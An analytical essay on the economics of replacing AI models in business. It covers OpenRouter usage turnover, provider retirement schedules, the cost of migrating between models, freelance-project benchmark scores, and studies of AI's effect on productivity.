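Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, tracked sales of the models on OpenRouter from February 2024 to October 2026. Twelve weeks after its launch period, the typical frontier model had lost half its share of customers' spending, and after a year about 4% of that share remained. Some customers switched this quickly because each improvement matters a great deal to them, but others switched because a supplier gave them no choice or because the new model was cheaper.

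### Four causes of replacement

An old model can lose its users for four reasons:

1. The buyer chooses a newer model.
2. A software vendor changes the model inside its product.
3. The provider retires the old model.
4. A cheaper model takes over the work.

A switch to a newer model is direct evidence that a business values extra capability only if the business chose to switch. Even then, the evidence is weak if both models cost the same, because the buyer only has to weigh the gain against the work of switching. For an office that processes 100,000 invoices a year, with mistakes that cost $6 each, lowering the error rate by a tenth of a percentage point saves $600 a year. A developer on OpenRouter can switch by changing one line of text, so even a barely noticeable improvement would justify the change.

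Software vendors often decide for their customers when to replace a model. GitHub (2026) told users of its programming assistant, Copilot, that it would drop Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several other models on 1 September 2026. Google Cloud offers model names that always point to the latest stable version, so firms that use them move to the next model automatically.

Employees with ChatGPT seats may have the least say over when their model is replaced. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, about four months after its release, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Firms that use the same model through the API can keep it until April 2027.

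OpenAI will retire GPT-4.1 in January 2027 and recommends GPT-6 Luna, its smallest model, as the replacement. Luna's input tokens cost a twentieth of what GPT-4.1's did in 2025. Customers who follow this recommendation will switch because they have to, but the change they are most likely to notice is a much lower bill.

### How fast developers move

Demirer and colleagues found that the ten most used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 handled about 60% of its tokens that month. The same ten had handled about 30% in September and none in February, before any of them had come out. *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) reports similar turnover in another set of usage records. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models dominated the early months, then lost share to newer models such as Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3.2.

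Turnover looks slower when measured by requests instead of tokens. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) uses account records licensed from OpenRouter that run to April 2026. The table covers the last 90 days of those records and shows how many models in each top ten were still there twelve weeks later.

| Ranked by | Models still in the top ten | Developers still in the top ten |
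|---|---|---|
| Requests | 80% | 90% |
| Tokens | 35% | 85% |
| Money spent | 35% | 80% |

A model can rank high on requests but low on tokens if it handles many short jobs, such as coding invoices. Businesses may therefore replace the models they use for routine work more slowly than the usual rankings suggest, although some short requests probably come from casual chat. Customers also seem to leave particular models much faster than they leave the companies that make them.

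Developers who switch models tend to do so quickly. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, found that, after three launches in early 2025, use of each new model jumped at release and settled within a few weeks. Fradkin also co-wrote the Demirer study, which grew out of this work, so the two aren't independent. Zhang and colleagues found the same speed in later data from a sample of 277 applications. A new frontier model typically joined an application's ten most used models within a week of reaching OpenRouter, and its share peaked after about four weeks. They also found that old models lost ground mainly because applications replaced them, not because the applications that relied on them lost business.

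Older models are replaced much faster in some uses than in others. The middle column below shows how long a frontier model takes to lose half its share of the tokens in each use, according to Zhang and colleagues. The last column gives their estimate of how much larger a model's share is than that of an equally priced model one standard deviation less capable, which is a large gap on their scale.

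| Use | Weeks until the share halves | Share of the more capable model |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 9 | 21 times as large |
| Technology | 14 | 8 times |
| Science | 15 | 6 times |
| Finance | 19 | 9 times |
| Legal | 22 | 5 times |
| Marketing | 22 | 5 times |
| Trivia | 37 | 1.7 times |
| Translation | No measurable decline | 6 times |

Demirer and colleagues found that programming and legal users adopted new models quickly, while trivia and marketing users had not yet moved to the latest version of their favourite model. The longer record shows the same pattern for programming and trivia, but in it legal users adopted new models at about the same pace as marketing users. If a few applications send most of the legal requests, one developer's decision to switch models could explain why legal adoption looked quick in the earlier data.

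More capable models are used much more, even at the same price, which is probably the best evidence in the marketplace data that buyers care about capability. But this evidence compares different models, and the more capable ones may have other advantages, such as better support for tools. The estimates for individual uses also rely on data that end in May 2025. Across the whole platform, the same step in capability went with about 24 times the share before that date and 13 times afterwards. Zhang and colleagues link the fall to traffic concentrating on a few frontier models that differ little in capability. The fall would also fit the sceptics' view that models had become good enough for more jobs, and the data can't separate the two explanations.

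Translation is the clearest case in which use of frontier models doesn't decline. Perhaps users have no reason to switch from a model that translates well enough. Zhang and colleagues suggest instead that translation users adopt a model so slowly that its use is still growing for most of its first year, which would hide a later decline.

A falling share also doesn't mean that customers have left. Total spending on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier model's first year. As a result, the median frontier model still on sale after a year brought in only 8% less money than it had soon after launch, even though its share had collapsed. Some firms may have kept existing jobs on the old model and given new work to newer ones. Spending grew quickly elsewhere too. Demirer and colleagues cite an estimate by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, that businesses' spending on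 API access rose from $3.5 billion at the start of 2025 to $8.4 billion by the middle of the year. But OpenRouter's revenue grew faster than that of the largest developers. If it had grown only as fast as theirs, the old model's revenue would have fallen by 67% to 78%.

### The Claude launches

In early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accounted for more than 80% of spending on OpenRouter. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February at nearly the same price, and within four weeks the older model had lost three quarters of its share. Demirer and colleagues found that use of Claude 3.5 fell almost one for one as use of 3.7 rose, with little effect on models from OpenAI or Google.

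Developers made this switch almost entirely by choice, since the old model was still available. It shows that they expected 3.7 to be better, but not how much better, because they had almost nothing to lose by switching.

Many customers stayed on Claude 3.7 Sonnet after the next model, Claude 4 Sonnet, launched. They may have preferred the older model's behaviour, or may not have thought the improvement was worth the testing. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) also found old and new versions of open-weight models in use side by side. It suggests that customers may keep a version they have already built into their software, but notes that a snapshot of usage can't prove this.

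Higher test scores also didn't always lead more developers to use a model. In spring 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 per million input tokens and scored 72.9% on a programming benchmark, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 and scored 60.4% without reasoning. Fradkin found that Gemini's use rose quickly but remained below Claude's. Gemini had been out for only a few weeks, and its free version had strict usage limits, so it might have caught up later. Fradkin suggests that Claude may have had a stronger brand, better integration with programming tools, or strengths the benchmark didn't measure.

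Zhang and colleagues attribute about four fifths of a frontier model's decline over a full year to newer models from other developers. The developer's own newer models account for 10% to 14%, or about a third if customers switch more readily within one company's range. The launch comparisons give the impression that a new model mostly takes users from its own predecessor because they covered only a few weeks, enough time for existing Claude users to move but not for rivals to win much new work.

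The rivals that gained share were newer but not necessarily more capable. Zhang and colleagues count any later release, including models that won customers by being cheap.

### When the new model is cheaper

Laboratories seldom cut the price of a closed model after launch. Zhang and colleagues found that list prices changed in fewer than 5% of months, and that changes on heavily used models were as likely to be increases as cuts. Yet the price of a given level of capability, speed and other features fell by 71% a year, because new models offered more for the money. A customer who wants a lower price therefore usually has to change models, and a switch made to save money looks like an upgrade.

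Borri and colleagues also correct Demirer and colleagues' finding, based on list prices, that the average price per token stayed roughly constant in 2025. Records of actual spending show that the price paid per token fell by about 30% during that period, even as customers got better models.

By April 2026, open-weight models handled 48% of OpenRouter's tokens but accounted for only 15% of spending. Their share of tokens had been 25% in December 2025. The two studies behind these figures may classify models differently, but cheap models had probably taken over some of the work.

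It is less clear that open-weight models took usage from closed models. In *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, a student thesis at New York University, Lisk (2026) estimated how demand shifted when prices changed between August 2025 and February 2026. When one product's price rose, demand for others of the same type (open or closed) responded about 15 times as strongly as demand for products of the other type. This suggests that a cheap open-weight model would mostly replace other open-weight models. Lisk grouped models into broader products to get enough variation in price, so some price changes reflect a different mix of models within a group. The data also end before the widely reported move to cheaper models in the summer of 2026.

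### Retirement dates

A firm can keep using a model it likes only until the provider shuts it down. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice, and OpenAI promises at least six months for most generally available models unless safety or legal compliance requires a faster change. The table lists recent examples, using dates from OpenAI's schedule and Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. Google's release dates come from *Gemini 弃用*, the Chinese version of its retirement page. Lifetimes are measured from the date in the model's technical name or, for Google models, from the release date.

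| Model | Version or release date | Notice | Shutdown | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | October 2026 | January 2027 | 29 months |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | October 2026 | January 2027 | 21 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | June 2026 | December 2026 | 16 months |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | October 2026 | April 2027 | 17 months |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | October 2025 | February 2026 | 12 months |
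| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | April 2026 | June 2026 | 13 months |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | June 2026 | August 2026 | 12 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | September 2026 | November 2026 | 14 months |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | February 2025 | Earliest date given at release | June 2026 | 16 months |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | July 2025 | Not stated | October 2026 (business cloud) | 15 months |

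OpenAI gave three months' notice that it would retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, half its stated minimum, and its schedule gives no reason. Google's dates can depend on which Google service a firm uses to access the model. In a post on Google's developer forum, *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a customer pointed out that the business cloud listed a date in October 2026 while the page for the ordinary API listed none. Google announced more retirements on 1 December 2026, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*.

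Suppliers retire models for reasons that have little to do with whether a customer needs a better one. Anthropic retires old models to free computing capacity for new ones. OpenAI told customers in 2026 that it wanted to improve reliability and simplify model selection, according to a copy of its email posted on its community forum under the title *Deprecation notice*.

Most customers on OpenRouter stop using a model before its provider announces its retirement, so retirement causes little of the turnover. Zhang and colleagues calculate that by the time of the announcement, typically eleven months after release, a model has only 2.5% of its peak share left. The customers who remain are perhaps the ones for whom the old model was good enough.

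In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) studied such customers by searching GitHub, where programmers store and share code, for changes that removed a retired model. An estimated 82% of these changes came after the shutdown date, so at least half of the software owners in the data were in no hurry to get a newer model, even one from the same supplier. But Kim left out changes made more than 30 days before the retirement announcement, so the figure doesn't cover customers who upgraded early by choice. Some late changes may only have cleaned up unused code. Of those that two reviewers confirmed as real moves to another model, 40% were repairs to working products.

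Developers were much more likely to move before a shutdown when they had longer notice. About 89% of the moves away from Anthropic's models came after shutdown, compared with 13% for OpenAI's Assistants API, a service that OpenAI closed after a year's notice. But moving off the Assistants API meant rewriting code instead of changing a model name, so developers may have planned for it more carefully even without the long notice.

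Only 8% of those who named a new model switched to a different provider, and 16% added a second provider while keeping the first. Most took the successor their provider recommended. When a provider forces an upgrade, its new model can therefore gain customers who didn't choose it for its capability.

### The work of changing models

Changing a model can be as simple as replacing its name. In 94% of the cases Kim studied, the name was written directly into the program, and in about a quarter, the developer had to edit it in three or more files. More complicated applications needed much more work.

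| Type of application | Files changed (median) | Lines of code added (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Sends prompts only | 2 | 6 |
| Agent with tools | 5 | 63 |
| Retrieves documents | 7 | 155 |
| Uses a fine-tuned model | 14 | 693 |

Among the cases that reviewers checked by hand, the three complex types needed between 224 and 411 lines. The fine-tuned group is small, with 62 cases. Fine-tuned models are especially exposed because they stop working when the provider retires the underlying model. OpenAI is also closing its self-service fine-tuning. Existing customers won't be able to start new training there after 6 January 2027, so those who want to fine-tune a successor will need another way to do it.

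A new model may reject requests that the old one accepted. Anthropic's newer models return an error if a program tries to adjust "temperature", a setting that controls how much answers vary. The firm may also have to rewrite its prompts. Kim cites a case study by Tripathi and colleagues of a company, Tursio, that had to rework its prompts after each of two forced moves to a new model. Kim also cites research by Wang and colleagues in which prompts written for one model made another substantially less accurate.

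The longest part of the work should be regression testing, in which a firm runs old cases through the new model to see whether anything has broken. An average score isn't enough for this. Xu and Wu, whose 2026 study Kim also cites, found that overall scores could hide individual tasks on which a new version did worse.

Suppose an office's old model codes 95,000 of 100,000 invoices correctly and a new one codes 97,000. The new model might fix 4,000 of the old errors but introduce 2,000 others. If the office's checks catch the old errors for $1.50 each, fixing 4,000 of them saves $6,000. If the new errors get past those checks and cost $6 each, they add $12,000 in costs. The more accurate model would then leave the office $6,000 worse off until it updated its checks.

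Few of the developers in Kim's sample seem to have looked for such problems. Only 4.5% of their change descriptions mention an evaluation or regression tests, although some developers may have tested without saying so. In about 8% of the confirmed moves, the application had been failing silently. One program for identifying dog breeds had returned "Golden Retriever" for every input after its model became unavailable.

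Customers of automation software can face the same work even if they haven't written any code. In *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*, Make warned that workflows using Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 would fail after that date and told customers to replace the model in each one themselves.

For routine work, replacing a retired model can cost far more than the tokens. If testing and changing the model takes one employee a week at $40 an hour, it costs $1,600. Processing 100,000 invoices a year on Haiku 5.5 costs about $35. An office whose model was already good enough would spend about 46 times its annual token bill on a forced change and gain nothing from it. A firm can avoid this by running an open-weight model on its own machines, since nobody else can switch it off.

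### Why larger firms may behave differently

Large companies seem less interested than developers in moving to cheap models. YipitData's *What Can Nearly 2 Quadrillion Annualized Tokens Tell Us About LLM Pricing* (2026) compared OpenRouter with a panel of enterprises that buy models through cloud services such as Amazon's Bedrock. The average price per token on OpenRouter fell by about 15% between the start of the year and the end of March. Prices for the enterprises hardly changed, and these companies sent a growing share of their tokens to high-end models.

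YipitData sells this kind of data and doesn't say how large the shift was. Many of the companies in its panel spend over $100 million a year on cloud services, so they are far from typical businesses. Anthropic had also cut the price of its Opus tier by two thirds in late 2025, which may have persuaded some of them to move up to it. The data end in May, before the summer in which many companies turned to cheaper models. Still, these firms could easily have bought something cheaper and chose not to, which is better evidence that they value capability than a switch between two models at the same price.

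YipitData suggests that reliability, performance, governance and trust in the supplier matter more to enterprises than the price of tokens. It didn't test these explanations, and several differences between customers would produce the same pattern. A start-up on OpenRouter may pay for every token out of a small budget and change models in an afternoon. A bank may have negotiated discounts with one cloud provider and need approval from its security and compliance staff before using a new model, so it has good reason to choose one that can handle everything it might need for the next year. Zhang and colleagues also expect enterprises with tested systems to change models more slowly than OpenRouter's customers, so a large firm can prefer frontier models and still be slow to replace them.

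Many firms also use one model for nearly all their work, as the Azure records showed. The share of firms using more than one doubled to nearly 50% in the two years to mid-2025, but Demirer and colleagues interpret this as experimentation. Similarly, the average OpenRouter account has used more than five models, but only 36% of applications used two or more in April 2026, according to Borri and colleagues.

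How quickly firms upgrade is an imperfect measure of how much they need better models. A firm that uses one model for both invoices and contracts has to choose one that can handle the contracts. When it upgrades, it also starts processing all its invoices with the new model, although they may not benefit. Its usage records would show a complete switch even if only a fraction of a percent of its tasks needed the new model.

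*State of AI* (2026), a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, grouped users by the month in which they first tried a model and found that most groups shrank quickly. In Tunguz's summary, the typical model kept 30% to 40% of its users after a month, while Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash kept 40% to 50%. A few early groups, which the study calls "foundational cohorts", kept using their model for a long time despite newer releases.

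The study's explanation is that these users had found the first model able to do their particular job. That would be evidence that better capabilities mattered to them at least once. But users who then ignore better models apparently find the one they have good enough, so their behavior supports both sides of the argument. The most striking examples are also a poor guide to office work. Some groups of DeepSeek users came back after leaving, but about 80% of DeepSeek's use on OpenRouter in late 2025 was role-play.

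The retention figures count accounts, so someone who tries a model once counts as much as a company that runs its whole product on it. Borri and colleagues tracked new accounts by provider and found that only 6% to 13% were still active in the twelfth week, with Anthropic's rate the highest. Because so many people try models and leave, an average retention rate is weak evidence about established business customers.

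Because of switching costs, a business that upgrades quickly may have less to gain from a better model than one that doesn't. The office that gains $600 a year from a slightly better model needs only an hour to switch, so it will upgrade at once. At the contract values given earlier, a legal department with 200 contracts a year might gain $4,400 from a model that is one percentage point better. But if testing and approval take four weeks of staff time, at a cost of $6,400, and the provider will retire the better model within a year, the department should keep its current one. In the usage data, the office would look like the customer that cares about capability, though the legal department has seven times as much to gain.

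## Whether better models create new business uses

The fourth premise of the good-enough argument is that firms' work stays the same. This is false if a better model lets firms do work they used to leave undone.

### From cheap AI to frontier demand

Azeem Azhar, who founded the newsletter Exponential View and invests in technology companies, told Fast Company Middle East that cheap, adequate AI gives people new habits, which "eventually generate demand for capabilities that only the frontier can satisfy". He also accepts that many jobs don't need the best model, and compares the extra capability to an 8K television, which owners can hardly tell from a 4K one.

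The first step of this argument is that people who use AI find more for it to do, and the second is that some of these new tasks are too hard for a cheap model. The evidence for the first step is fairly good. Companies such as Harvey and Coinbase moved to cheaper models and spent the savings on more tokens. In a summer 2026 interview, published as Excess Returns' *Full Transcript*, Azhar gave the example of an investor who wants to map all of a company's suppliers. Five years ago this took so long that the investor might not have bothered.

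The second step is less certain. A mid-tier model can probably map suppliers too. Frontier models' share of use has recently fallen on both OpenRouter and Ramp, although OpenRouter's customers moved to much more capable models during 2025. New habits may therefore mostly create demand for models that were at the frontier some months earlier.

### Freelance projects as a test

The Remote Labor Index gives better evidence that frontier models can take on different work. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a data company, introduced it in October 2025. It contains 240 projects, most of them samples of past work bought from freelancers on the marketplace Upwork (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025, *Remote Labor Index*). Each project has a written brief, the files needed and the professional's finished work. The projects include animated advertisements, architectural drawings, product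 designs, video games and data analysis. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the averages were 28.9 hours and $633.

Three people compare an agent's work on each project with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The majority decides, and the agent's score is the share of projects that pass.

Unlike routine tasks, each of these projects happens once, the brief leaves a lot to the worker's judgement, and the result can't be checked against a ledger. Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed marking schemes but found that a design could meet every listed requirement and still fall below professional standards.

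The October 2025 scores come from their paper and the July 2026 scores from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic published the November scores.

| Agent or model | Scores published | Projects completed acceptably |
|---|---|---|
| Manus, the best agent at launch | October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% |
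| Claude Fable 5.1 | November 2026 | 17.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% |

Better harnesses explain part of the rise. By July, the Center for AI Safety was giving each agent a computer with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours, and a second agent that criticised the work and sent it back for revision. But Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 were compared within a single set of results, so Fable 5.2's lead is probably due more to the model.

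The top model's lead is much smaller on tests closer to ordinary office work. Fable and Opus score about the same on AA-Briefcase. On AutomationBench, Anthropic lists Google's cheaper Gemini 4 Carbon at 53.9% and Fable at 51.4%.

### Work that firms leave undone

A small company may have many projects that it never commissions because they are worth less to it than a freelancer would charge. An agent makes such a project worth trying when

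success rate × value of the project > cost of the attempt.

The Center for AI Safety allowed up to $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5. Evaluators took an average of 11.4 minutes to check a project in the original study, which costs about $7.60 at a wage of $40 an hour. If every attempt used its whole budget, the figures would be:

| | Success rate | Cost of one attempt | Least the project must be worth |
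|---|---|---|---|
| Best agent of October 2025 | 2.5% | $57.60 | $2,304 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | $57.60 | $270 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | $157.60 | $382 |

In 2025 a firm would almost never have gained by trying an agent on a project like this, because a freelancer usually charged less than $2,304. Now it can gain on projects worth a few hundred dollars. The premise that work stays the same is therefore false for firms with such projects.

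On these figures, though, more projects are worth trying with the second-tier model than with Fable, the top one, because each attempt costs less. Fable is the better choice only for projects worth more than $500. That threshold would fall if Fable didn't use its full budget, which seems likely because the Center set the budgets high enough that most projects wouldn't reach them.

A firm can do better than these averages by learning which projects suit an agent. In 2025, agents already matched professionals at several kinds of sound editing, some advertisements and logos, and simple interactive charts. A firm that wanted only those things may not have needed later models. The projects that agents completed successfully were also cheaper than average. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects, but these made up only 1.2% of the total value, or $1,720 out of $143,991.

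Someone still has to check the work carefully. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude. When the Center for AI Safety tried using an AI judge instead of people, the judge accepted nearly three times as many of GPT-5.5's projects as the human evaluators did.

The index also leaves out work that requires talking to the client or working in a team. Many businesses seldom need animation or 3D design, so better scores on these projects matter little to them unless the improvement carries over to other open-ended work.

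### What Anthropic's revenue can show

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's November report on the company's securities filing. This twelvefold rise has several possible causes besides new business uses created by better models.

In the interview with Excess Returns, Azhar estimated that the whole market's revenues had tripled in the year to early 2026. At that rate, Anthropic's quarterly revenue would have reached only about $4 billion. The other $13 billion or so came from growing faster than the market. Better models may account for much of that, and probably for some of the market's growth, so the calculation doesn't isolate their effect.

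Anthropic cut the price of its Opus tier by two thirds in late 2025, so higher prices for the same model don't explain the rise in revenue. But customers who moved to a more expensive tier would have raised revenue without using AI for more work. When Fable 5 came out in June, it cost twice as much as Opus 4.8, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

Distribution helped too, because many companies can buy Claude from a cloud provider they already use.

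Azhar attributes Anthropic's success in coding to customers who are technically able, willing to pay and able to test whether the code works. Most office work lacks at least such a test. But coding probably doesn't fully explain Anthropic's success, because the company also received most of what Vercel's customers spent on back-office agents.

The timing suggests that Anthropic's most expensive model wasn't the main cause of its revenue growth. Fortune's figures show revenue growing by about $6.8 billion (144%) in the second quarter and $5.4 billion (47%) in the third, the first full quarter after Fable 5's release. Much of the growth therefore came while Opus was the best model most customers could buy. Opus was a frontier model then, so capability may still have mattered a lot.

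Revenue also doesn't show what customers got for their money. A company whose agents rewrite the same code five times adds to Anthropic's sales without doing anything new.

### When people are the bottleneck

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects more than progress in capabilities will. They still expect models to keep improving quickly and call AI transformative, and Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compared it to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). The argument about the speed of change concerns society as a whole, but the same reasoning suggests that a firm gains little from a better model until the firm changes how it works.

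Azhar agrees with much of this, although he expects demand for frontier models to grow. He compares AI to electricity in factories. Owners first hung light bulbs, which let people work longer. They then replaced the central steam engine with an electric motor but kept its belts and pulleys. The largest gains came when they redesigned the whole process, as Henry Ford did with the moving assembly line. Azhar thinks most companies are still at one of the first two stages with AI, and that buying more chatbot licences won't get them to the third.

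The best measurements of this bottleneck come from software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers. Tools that complete a line of code raised coding activity by 40%. The cumulative increase was 140% with agents that work alongside the programmer and 180% with agents that work alone. But the number of projects rose by only 50%, and releases of finished software by 30%, according to MIT Sloan. IT Brew reports increases of 741% in lines of code and 20% in releases for the agents that work alongside the programmer.

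Demirer, Musolff and Yang attribute the difference to the work that people still do. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that extra AI is a poor replacement for human effort that is in short supply. A standard formula with that elasticity shows how much this matters:

releases = (0.57 × *C*⁻³ + 0.43 × *H*⁻³)^(−1/3).

Here *C* is coding activity and *H* is everything people still do, such as deciding what to build and reviewing the result. Both equal 1 before AI. The weights are an assumption, chosen so that a 180% rise in coding activity gives the observed 30% rise in releases.

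| Change | Rise in releases |
|---|---|
| Coding activity 2.8 times as high | 30% |
| Coding activity 5.6 times as high | 32% |
| Unlimited coding activity | 33% |
| Coding activity 2.8 times as high and 10% more human capacity | 42% |

In this example, a model that doubled coding activity again would add almost nothing, while a modest increase in what people can review and decide would add a lot. A better model would therefore help mainly if it took over some of that human work, perhaps by testing its own code or by making so few mistakes that people could check less of it.

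The study can't separate the effect of better models from that of better tools, since both improved together. Releases may also have become larger, or may take longer to appear. But Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a similar pattern in four app marketplaces, where the number of new apps rose moderately but total usage didn't rise. AI helped developers make new products, but people apparently didn't gain more time or desire to use them.

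### What companies report

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed nearly 750 finance executives at American companies between November 2025 and January 2026. About 59% of the companies had invested in AI in 2025. The executives at the others gave these reasons, among others, for not investing:

| Reason | Share of companies that hadn't invested |
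|---|---|
| The technology is too immature | 42% |
| Staff lack training | 36% |
| Privacy | 36% |
| Uncertainty about what AI can do | 33% |
| AI doesn't apply to the industry | 21% |
| AI is too expensive | 18% |

Executives who gave the most common reason for holding back apparently didn't think existing AI could do what they needed, which counts against the good-enough argument. But executives who haven't used a technology may misjudge it. About 85% of companies expected to invest in 2026, so most of those holding back planned to start within a year. Few of them mentioned cost, which suggests that cheaper models alone wouldn't have persuaded them to invest sooner.

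Executives thought AI had raised output per worker by an average of 1.8% in 2025, but their estimates of its effect on revenue and employment implied a gain of only 0.6%. Baslandze and colleagues think much of the difference reflects a delay before the improvements bring in revenue. It could also reflect optimism, or time saved that didn't lead to more sales.

The implied gains were most closely associated with companies that invested to develop new or better products and reach customers, and less with those trying to cut costs. This supports the idea that much of AI's value lies in new work. But companies that develop new products may have been growing faster anyway, and the survey doesn't distinguish frontier models from cheaper ones.

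### Experiments that vary the model

Few experiments give workers different models and measure what they produce. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) describes one with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Each did a professional task, such as evaluating suppliers' contracts or analysing a statistical test, using one of 13 models or no AI. The average task took 26 minutes. Experienced people in the same field graded the work from 0 to 7, and a grade of at least 5 doubled the $15 payment.

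Merali dated each model by how many months after ChatGPT's November 2022 launch it was released. The paper came out in December 2025, so all the models are at least a year old now.

Using any model raised the average grade from 3.3 to 3.9. Each year of model progress was associated with an 8% fall in task time, or about two minutes on a 25-minute task. The fall was 10.7% for analysis and writing. For tasks that required other software, such as making slides, it was 4.8% and statistically indistinguishable from zero. However, participants had only a text chatbot, while today's agents can use the other software themselves.

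The 8% figure probably overstates what a firm gains by upgrading. Merali treated people without AI as if they had a model from November 2022, so the figure includes some of the benefit of moving from no AI to any AI. Among people who had AI, a model trained with ten times as much computing power was associated with a time saving of about 6%, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero effect.

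On the analysis and writing tasks, the quality of the models' own answers rose by half a grade for each tenfold increase in computing power, and the best models averaged more than 6. People working alone averaged 3.5, while people working with AI averaged about 4.3, regardless of how powerful their model was. The people working with AI improved the weaker models' answers but made the strongest models' answers worse.

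This supports the sceptics in the case of a firm that only gives its employees a chatbot, because a better model did not improve the finished work. But a firm that used the best model's answer after a light check might have got work almost two grades higher. The benefit depended on how the firm divided the work between its employees and the model, much as Kapoor and Azhar would expect. Employees who know their company and its customers may add more than these participants could on an unfamiliar task, so the result isn't a good reason to stop them from editing.

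An earlier experiment, which Merali (2024) published under the same main title, found that better models did improve quality. In the experiment, 300 professional translators completed 1,800 tasks. A tenfold increase in a model's computing power made them 12.3% faster and raised their grades by 0.18 standard deviations, a small improvement. The gains were four times as large for less skilled translators. Translation is fairly routine, so better models still helped with at least some routine work in 2024. Those models are now old, and current cheap ones may leave little room for improvement.

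METR's pilot found a much larger effect, a 1.8-times speed-up, but its participants spent eight hours on one technical problem, while Merali's spent less than half an hour with a chatbot. Upgrades may therefore be worth more to firms that give AI larger tasks.

### How long it takes for frontier capability to get cheaper

A firm that never buys a top model can still benefit from it later. Cheaper models catch up as laboratories improve their methods, and sometimes by training on the outputs of stronger models (distillation). The firm's loss from waiting depends largely on how long cheaper models take to catch up.

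The comparisons below combine the Remote Labor Index scores with findings from earlier sections. The last three rows assume that the price of a given capability keeps falling by 71% a year, the rate Zhang and colleagues found on OpenRouter.

| Measure | Delay |
|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 passes Fable 5's score on the Remote Labor Index | No more than five months |
| Open-weight models match the best closed model on GPQA (first half of 2025) | 13 weeks |
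| A given capability falls to half its price | 7 months |
| A given capability falls to a quarter of its price | 13 months |
| A given capability falls to an 80th of its price | 3.5 years |

The first comparison covers the period from Fable 5's release in June to the publication of Opus 5.5's score in November. Opus 5.5 scores higher than Fable 5.1 on the index and costs 60% less per token.

The best current estimate is that frontier capability becomes available at half the price after about half a year, and at a quarter of the price after a year or more. If that holds, a model at Opus 5.5's current price will match Fable 5.2 on the Remote Labor Index in about May 2027. That date is rough because the two index scores come from different test runs, and cheaper models may catch up faster on science questions than on difficult projects.

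The delay before the smallest models catch up is even less certain. Haiku costs an 80th as much as Fable. If prices fell at the much faster rate seen for GPT-4's capability, a drop that large would take about 15 months instead of three and a half years.

### What waiting costs

The firm with 100,000 invoices and 200 contracts a year would gain about $3,750 in six months by upgrading to Fable, after the extra cost of tokens, if Fable is one percentage point better than its current model at both. If a cheaper model will be just as good by the end of that period, buying Fable now means changing models twice instead of once. At $1,600 for a week of staff time, the firm should buy now only if the extra change takes less than about two and a third weeks of staff time.

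An employee with a chat subscription can change models with almost no effort, so they have less reason to wait. If each year of progress cuts the time a task takes by 8%, someone half a year behind the frontier takes about 4% longer. For a person who does ten hours of AI-assisted work a week, that is 24 minutes, or $16 at $40 an hour. The loss is about $69 a month, nearly three times the cost of asking Fable 30 questions a day. But the 8% figure is probably too high, so the true loss could easily be less than that cost.

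Waiting can hurt a firm more when a better model makes a new product possible, because a competitor may launch first. However, half a year is a short time to retrain staff and redesign a process. If a firm needs longer, the capability may be much cheaper by the time the firm is ready to use it. The firm can start reorganising with a cheaper model, since clean records and good test cases will be useful with any later one.

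A firm that waits can still run a sample of its difficult work through each new top model to find out what has become possible. Reviewing all 200 of last year's contracts with Fable would cost about $56 in tokens, though a lawyer would have to spend much longer reading the results.
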